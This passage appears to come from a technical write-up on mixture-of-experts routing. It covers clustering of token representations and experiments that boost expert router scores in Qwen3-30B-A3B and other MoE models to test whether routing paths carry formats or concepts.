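Groups based on the blind part mostly contain one token repeated, while those based on the visible part contain different tokens with a common function. This is good evidence that the visible part discards much of a token's identity. The variety of tokens doesn't measure purity, because a group that mixed unrelated concepts would also contain many different tokens. The evidence for purity is the automated rating, which at least 95% of the groups passed in all three versions, including the one based on information the router can't read.

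A sample of ten tokens is also small. It misses a theme that makes up a tenth of the group 35% of the time.

Size may explain part of the difference in the table. The visible part has at most 32 dimensions, and the blind part has at least 2,848. Any small part of the vector holds less information about which token it came from, so k-means would probably find more varied groups in it. Clustering a random 32-dimensional part of the vector would control for size.

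Paths could be measured the same way as experts, by collecting the latents that best predict a path and counting the groups they form. The same count should be made for clusters of tokens that ignore routing, such as k-means clusters of the full vector, matched to the paths in number and size. If paths had fewer groups of latents than these clusters, the sequence of experts would be adding something beyond dividing tokens more finely. Exclusivity would need a separate check, because a catalogue of paths is much less useful if each concept is scattered over thousands of them.

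### Forcing tokens onto a path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether paths affect what a model does. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the expert that most often ranked first for a set of example tokens. They then added a fixed amount to that expert's router score while the model generated text, and compared the result with the effect of giving the same boost to a path of randomly chosen experts.

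Paths for formats had a large effect. Moving the colon of a Python type annotation onto the path for clock times raised digits from 9% of the output to 79%, while moving it onto a random path gave 2%. Boosting the clock-time path for only the first four tokens still raised digits to 60%, which suggests that a run of digits continues on its own once it has begun.

Paths for concepts mostly changed probabilities. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as probable as a random path did, and words from a separate list about twelve times as probable. The probability was still under 1%, and the generated text changed little. Chinese and English words have no tokens in common, so the effect can't simply be repetition of the words used to build the path.

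Other concepts gave weaker support to the idea that each path has one meaning. Of nine concepts, the effect was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and not reliable for the other six. Promoting the path for nature lowered the odds of words about nature by about a third and raised the odds of religious words about fivefold, so nature is not that path's single meaning.

These paths also differ from those of Ye and colleagues, who group tokens only if they match in every layer. On average, the most common top expert in a layer was the top expert for only 47% of religious tokens, compared with 19% for a set of generic tokens. If the layers were independent, about one religious token in 900 would follow the shared path through nine layers. The real share is probably higher, since routing in one layer is related to routing in the next, but tokens for the same concept evidently follow many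 paths.

The boost also raised the chosen expert's routing weight to about 0.96, well above the 0.42 or so that the top expert gets in the unmodified model. With the weight set to 0.42, the religious experts still made religious words 3.5 times as probable as in the unmodified model, while random experts didn't make them more probable. The effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. The choice of experts therefore matters at realistic weights, but only when one expert has much more weight than the others.

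Results varied in other models. The same kind of path for religion made religious words 3.2 times as likely as a random path did in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE, but had no positive effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues also removed one naturally selected expert from the religion path at a single layer, which did not reliably reduce religious words more than removing another expert did. The model may compensate for one missing expert, and they haven't yet tried removing a whole path.
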